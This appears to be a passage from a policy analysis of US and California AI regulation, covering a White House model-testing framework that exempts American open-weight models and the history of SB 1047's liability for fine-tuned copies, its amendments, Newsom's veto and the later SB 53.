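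Companies may refuse the tests, but industry executives told the Journal that skipping them would be risky. They had reason to think so, because on 12 June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the arrangement as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

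The exemption fits the NTIA's plan for officials to test leading closed models as a warning of what open ones would soon be able to do. But the agency also wanted some open models tested before release, the last point at which anyone can stop them, and the framework omits this test.

For now the gap may do little harm, because American open models trail both the best closed models and the best Chinese open ones, whose release American reviewers cannot block. It would matter a good deal if an American company published the weights of a frontier model. People familiar with the framework expected that an exempt model might face review later if its abilities jumped, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency. That approach would resemble the NTIA's position of "not at this time".

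Outsiders cannot check what would trigger such a review. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House announced the framework was final without disclosing the document or the tests. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The NTIA had wanted test results made public as far as possible.

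In 2024, Meta asked for open models to be treated the same as closed ones, and they are now treated more leniently than closed ones. No public evidence shows that Meta obtained the exemption. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the White House largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the framework. The Journal's sources thought in August that Meta might not have to submit anything. But the exemption does not cover closed models such as Muse Wonder. If one of them reaches the top level in hacking, Meta will face the same request for early access as OpenAI and Anthropic.

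## SB 1047 and the dispute over who answers for a modified model

SB 1047 would have made the company that trained a very large AI model responsible for many of the copies that other people modified. This mattered more to Meta, which published its model weights, than to rivals that did not. Amendments in summer 2024 narrowed this responsibility but did not remove it. Newsom then vetoed the bill without mentioning open weights in his veto message.

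### What the bill required in June 2024

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the bill in detail for a hearing on 18 June, including amendments that Wiener accepted that day. The bill applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power. No known model was that large. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reports that Llama 3.1 405B, released five weeks later, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations by Meta's count. That is 38 percent of the threshold, so the bill would not have covered it, though it could easily have covered a successor.

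Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, either from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting on its own in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them; or other harms of similar gravity.

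Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause such harm and add reasonable safeguards. From 2028 it would also need a certificate from an outside auditor. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

The state attorney general would enforce these rules. Penalties could reach 10 percent of the developer's non-labour spending on the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. A court could also order the developer to shut the model down or delete its weights, but only if harm had occurred or a threat was imminent.

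### Meta's letter and Wiener's replies

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, sent Wiener a five-page letter of objections in June. It was the first time Meta had publicly attacked a state's attempt to regulate AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta was not on the committee's list of opponents for the 18 June hearing, though two of its trade associations were.

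Sherman wrote that no benchmarks existed for the safety tests the bill called for, so it would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". Supporters replied that Meta had already promised such tests. Ari Kagan, speaking for one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that Meta, Google and OpenAI had made similar commitments in Seoul a month earlier (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024). Representative Zoe Lofgren later made the same complaint about missing standards. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, pointed to draft NIST guidance and argued that lawmakers who wait for completely clear standards will never pass anything.

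The bill did not require any particular benchmark. Developers would design their own tests and describe them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. A company that makes a voluntary promise decides for itself whether its tests were good enough, but under SB 1047 a court might have decided that after a disaster, with no agreed standard to go by. Sherman had a valid point here, though it applied to closed models as much as to open ones.

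Sherman also objected to "disproportionate obligations on model developers", who might have to answer for what others did with their technology, as reported in GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California’s AI Regulations*. The letter warned that this would discourage open releases like Llama, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*.

Wiener replied that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing" and that its liability was extremely narrow, covering only catastrophes for which developers would probably be liable anyway. This did not really answer Meta's warning, since a law can permit open releases and still make them too risky for a cautious company. But if Wiener was right about existing liability, the bill added less legal risk than Meta suggested.

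### Who answers for a fine-tuned copy

Suppose a company publishes a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, and a stranger downloads and fine-tunes it. Under the June text, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the stranger would become the developer of a new covered model and take on a developer's duties. If it used fewer, the copy would count as a "covered model derivative" and the original company would remain responsible for its safety.

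The limit was very high, equal to 30 percent of the computing power used to train the original model in this example and almost 80 percent of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Under the May version of the bill, one developer could alter another's model indefinitely without taking over the liability, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*. A June draft made the second developer responsible once fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original model's training computing power, and the committee replaced that percentage with the fixed limit.

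Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with far less data than its original training required. The committee's analysis cited OpenAI's statement that behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples. At about 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), 100 examples come to roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked specifications that the committee thought roughly right, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

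The computing power needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. If the model in the example also trained on 13 trillion tokens, the stranger could begin to change its behaviour with about one twenty-millionth of the computing power the limit allowed. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across that range, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible."

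This admission was striking because the committee supported the bill, but it proves less than it seems to. A change in behaviour can be harmless, such as a new tone of voice, and the bill required only "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. Still, after people had cheaply removed Llama 2's safeguards, a developer had to assume that somebody would do the same to its next model.

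Supporters thought this was a reason to keep a dangerous model private. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped a release, that was a sign somebody should have stopped it. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another sponsor of the bill, said that a company that imposes such a severe risk on the public without good justification should take responsibility for the consequences.

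Their answer works best for fine-tuning on small amounts of data. A hundred examples can train a model to stop refusing requests while adding little to its knowledge of biology. If the altered copy can help someone make a weapon, that ability almost certainly came from its original training. The developer can check for this before release by removing the safeguards itself and testing what the model can do.

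Meta's objection is stronger when someone adds a lot of training. At 2024 prices, 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $30 million, so a well-funded group could have spent $20 million teaching a model about dangerous viruses, and the original developer would still have been responsible for the modified copy. No test before release could show what the model would learn from data the developer had never seen.

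A lower limit would have protected Meta from such cases, but it would also have classified more people who fine-tune models as "developers", who would have to write safety protocols and pay auditors. The committee proposed letting a new state agency adjust the limit from 2027 rather than resolving this trade-off itself.

Both sides compared AI companies with carmakers. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz said the bill was like holding a manufacturer liable for every accident caused by a driver who had modified the car. Ahmed Banafa of San José State University compared the bill to holding a carmaker responsible when its seat belts fail. Midha's comparison fits the group that spends $20 million on new training, while Banafa's is closer to the case of a model whose safeguards anyone can remove for a few hundred dollars, since the developer knows about that weakness when it publishes the weights.

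The bill also left unclear whether a model's benefits counted in deciding if its risk was reasonable. Understanding AI gave the example of a model that helps with one very damaging cyberattack but also helps thousands of companies find their own security flaws. Meta might have argued that those benefits made the risk reasonable, but nobody could say whether a court would agree. Understanding AI expected cautious lawyers to advise against releasing any open model above the threshold.

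### What the amendments changed

The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that requiring developers to build a shutdown mechanism into their models would make open releases harder. In June, the committee made the clearest improvement for open models by limiting this duty to copies the developer controls, so it no longer applied to downloaded models. Lofgren still warned in August that the bill required "kill switches" that would ruin businesses built on open models. Wiener replied that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession, and the bill's text supports him.

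Wiener made a larger set of changes on 15 August, which Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, described for the sponsors. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), compares with the June version as follows:

| Subject | June 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Release ban | Unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" critical harm | Unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable" critical harm |
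| Fine-tuner becomes a developer | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations | At 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million |
| False safety certificates | Perjury | Existing law on false documents |
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division under a new board | An existing agency, with the new board kept |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

Most of these changes made the bill milder, although the audits would have started two years earlier. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence cases, and under the final text, courts would have had to consider how a company's precautions compared with those of similar developers. Developers no longer had to specify their tests before training began. Together, these changes partly addressed Meta's complaint about missing benchmarks.

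The $10 million limit mainly helped people who fine-tune models. Calvin explained that anyone who spent less would have no obligations under the bill, and that no agency could lower the amount. This protected startups building on Llama but left Meta responsible for what they built.

The final wording, however, defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes every copy fine-tuned for $10 million or less, including the kind that caused most of the argument. It looks like a drafting mistake, since nothing in Calvin's summary suggests that Wiener meant to free the original developer from responsibility. Meta could not have relied on it much anyway, because the release ban also covered the original model, and a company that published one might still have "materially enabled" harm done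 with a cheaply altered copy.

Two exceptions resembled the marginal-risk test that Meta had urged on the NTIA. Harm did not count if the developer's model had not materially enabled it, or if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from a source other than a covered model. A developer could therefore cite a library that held the same instructions, but not a competitor's covered model that would supply them.

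Meta's central objection therefore still applied to the final bill, though less strongly. The original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives would not cause critical harm. The bill also voided any contract term that shifted liability to users in exchange for access to a model, so Meta could not have protected itself through the Llama licence.

Meta showed little interest in negotiating. A week before the August amendments, its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times editorial board that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix" (Los Angeles Times, *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears*, 2024). He said that Meta shared Wiener's goals but worried about open-source innovation. Anthropic, by contrast, had proposed specific changes in July, and Wiener said the amendments took its concerns into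 account. Meta declined to discuss the amendments, while Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI complained that they appeased a couple of leading companies and did little for universities and open-source developers.

### How much Meta influenced the veto

*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objected mainly to the bill's criteria for choosing which models to regulate. The governor wrote that thresholds based on size and cost could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in high-risk settings, and called for rules based on evidence about AI's development. The message mentions neither Meta nor fine-tuning.

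Newsom's point about small models matches Meta's argument to the NTIA that computing power is a poor proxy for risk. But he disagreed with Meta on other points, writing that California cannot wait for a catastrophe before acting and that a California-only approach may well be justified, whereas Meta wanted one federal standard. His argument about small models could also support a broader law as easily as a narrower one. Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

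Other opponents came closer to Newsom's reasoning. The California Chamber of Commerce had written in June that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". Lofgren's letter of 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), supported rules "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and the veto message contains the same eight words. This could be a coincidence, but Newsom had good reason to listen to Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for AI. On 15 August, she and seven other California Democrats in Congress asked him to veto the bill if it passed.

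Lofgren also argued in her letter that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for misuse. She cited Meta's decision not to release some advanced models in Europe as evidence that strict rules make companies hold products back, so Meta's conduct could help its case. She also cited the NTIA's advice against restricting open weights, but that advice gave her limited support, both because SB 1047 set the same duties for open and closed models and because the NTIA had recommended standard tests and some compulsory audits.

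Some critics of the bill had less at stake in Llama's success than Meta did. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August that they supported responsible AI development but wanted the bill changed so that it would not harm the open-source community. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a non-profit research group, and Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open models. After the legislature passed the amended bill, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), which presented Mozilla as a long-standing opponent of Big Tech, warned that the bill would further concentrate AI in the hands of a few large companies.

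Newsom's doubts also seem to have begun before Meta's letter. The Markup quotes him warning against overregulation and chasing "a shiny object", apparently at an AI symposium in May. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes one of the bill's sponsors blaming the power of the "deep pocketed tech industry" after the veto, but neither the sponsors nor Wiener singled out Meta. Meta added to the pressure on Newsom, but he would probably have vetoed the bill anyway, because Google, Andreessen Horowitz, more than 130 startup founders and eight members of Congress also objected to it.

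### What California passed instead

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's leaders. Wiener drew on the group's report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

SB 53 kept SB 1047's disclosure requirements. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents within 15 days, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The law also protects whistleblowers and provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The attorney general can seek penalties from companies that break the disclosure rules, but the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI.

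The new law still uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, even though Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for relying on size. This suggests that he objected less to the threshold than to what the bill required of developers above it.

SB 53 has no special rules for open weights. A company above the threshold can publish a model's weights if it makes the required disclosures, and the law does not make it liable for what others do by fine-tuning them. Meta's main objection to SB 1047 therefore did not apply to SB 53, which Meta described as a step towards balanced regulation. Wiener's office said the law turned voluntary safety commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into binding rules.
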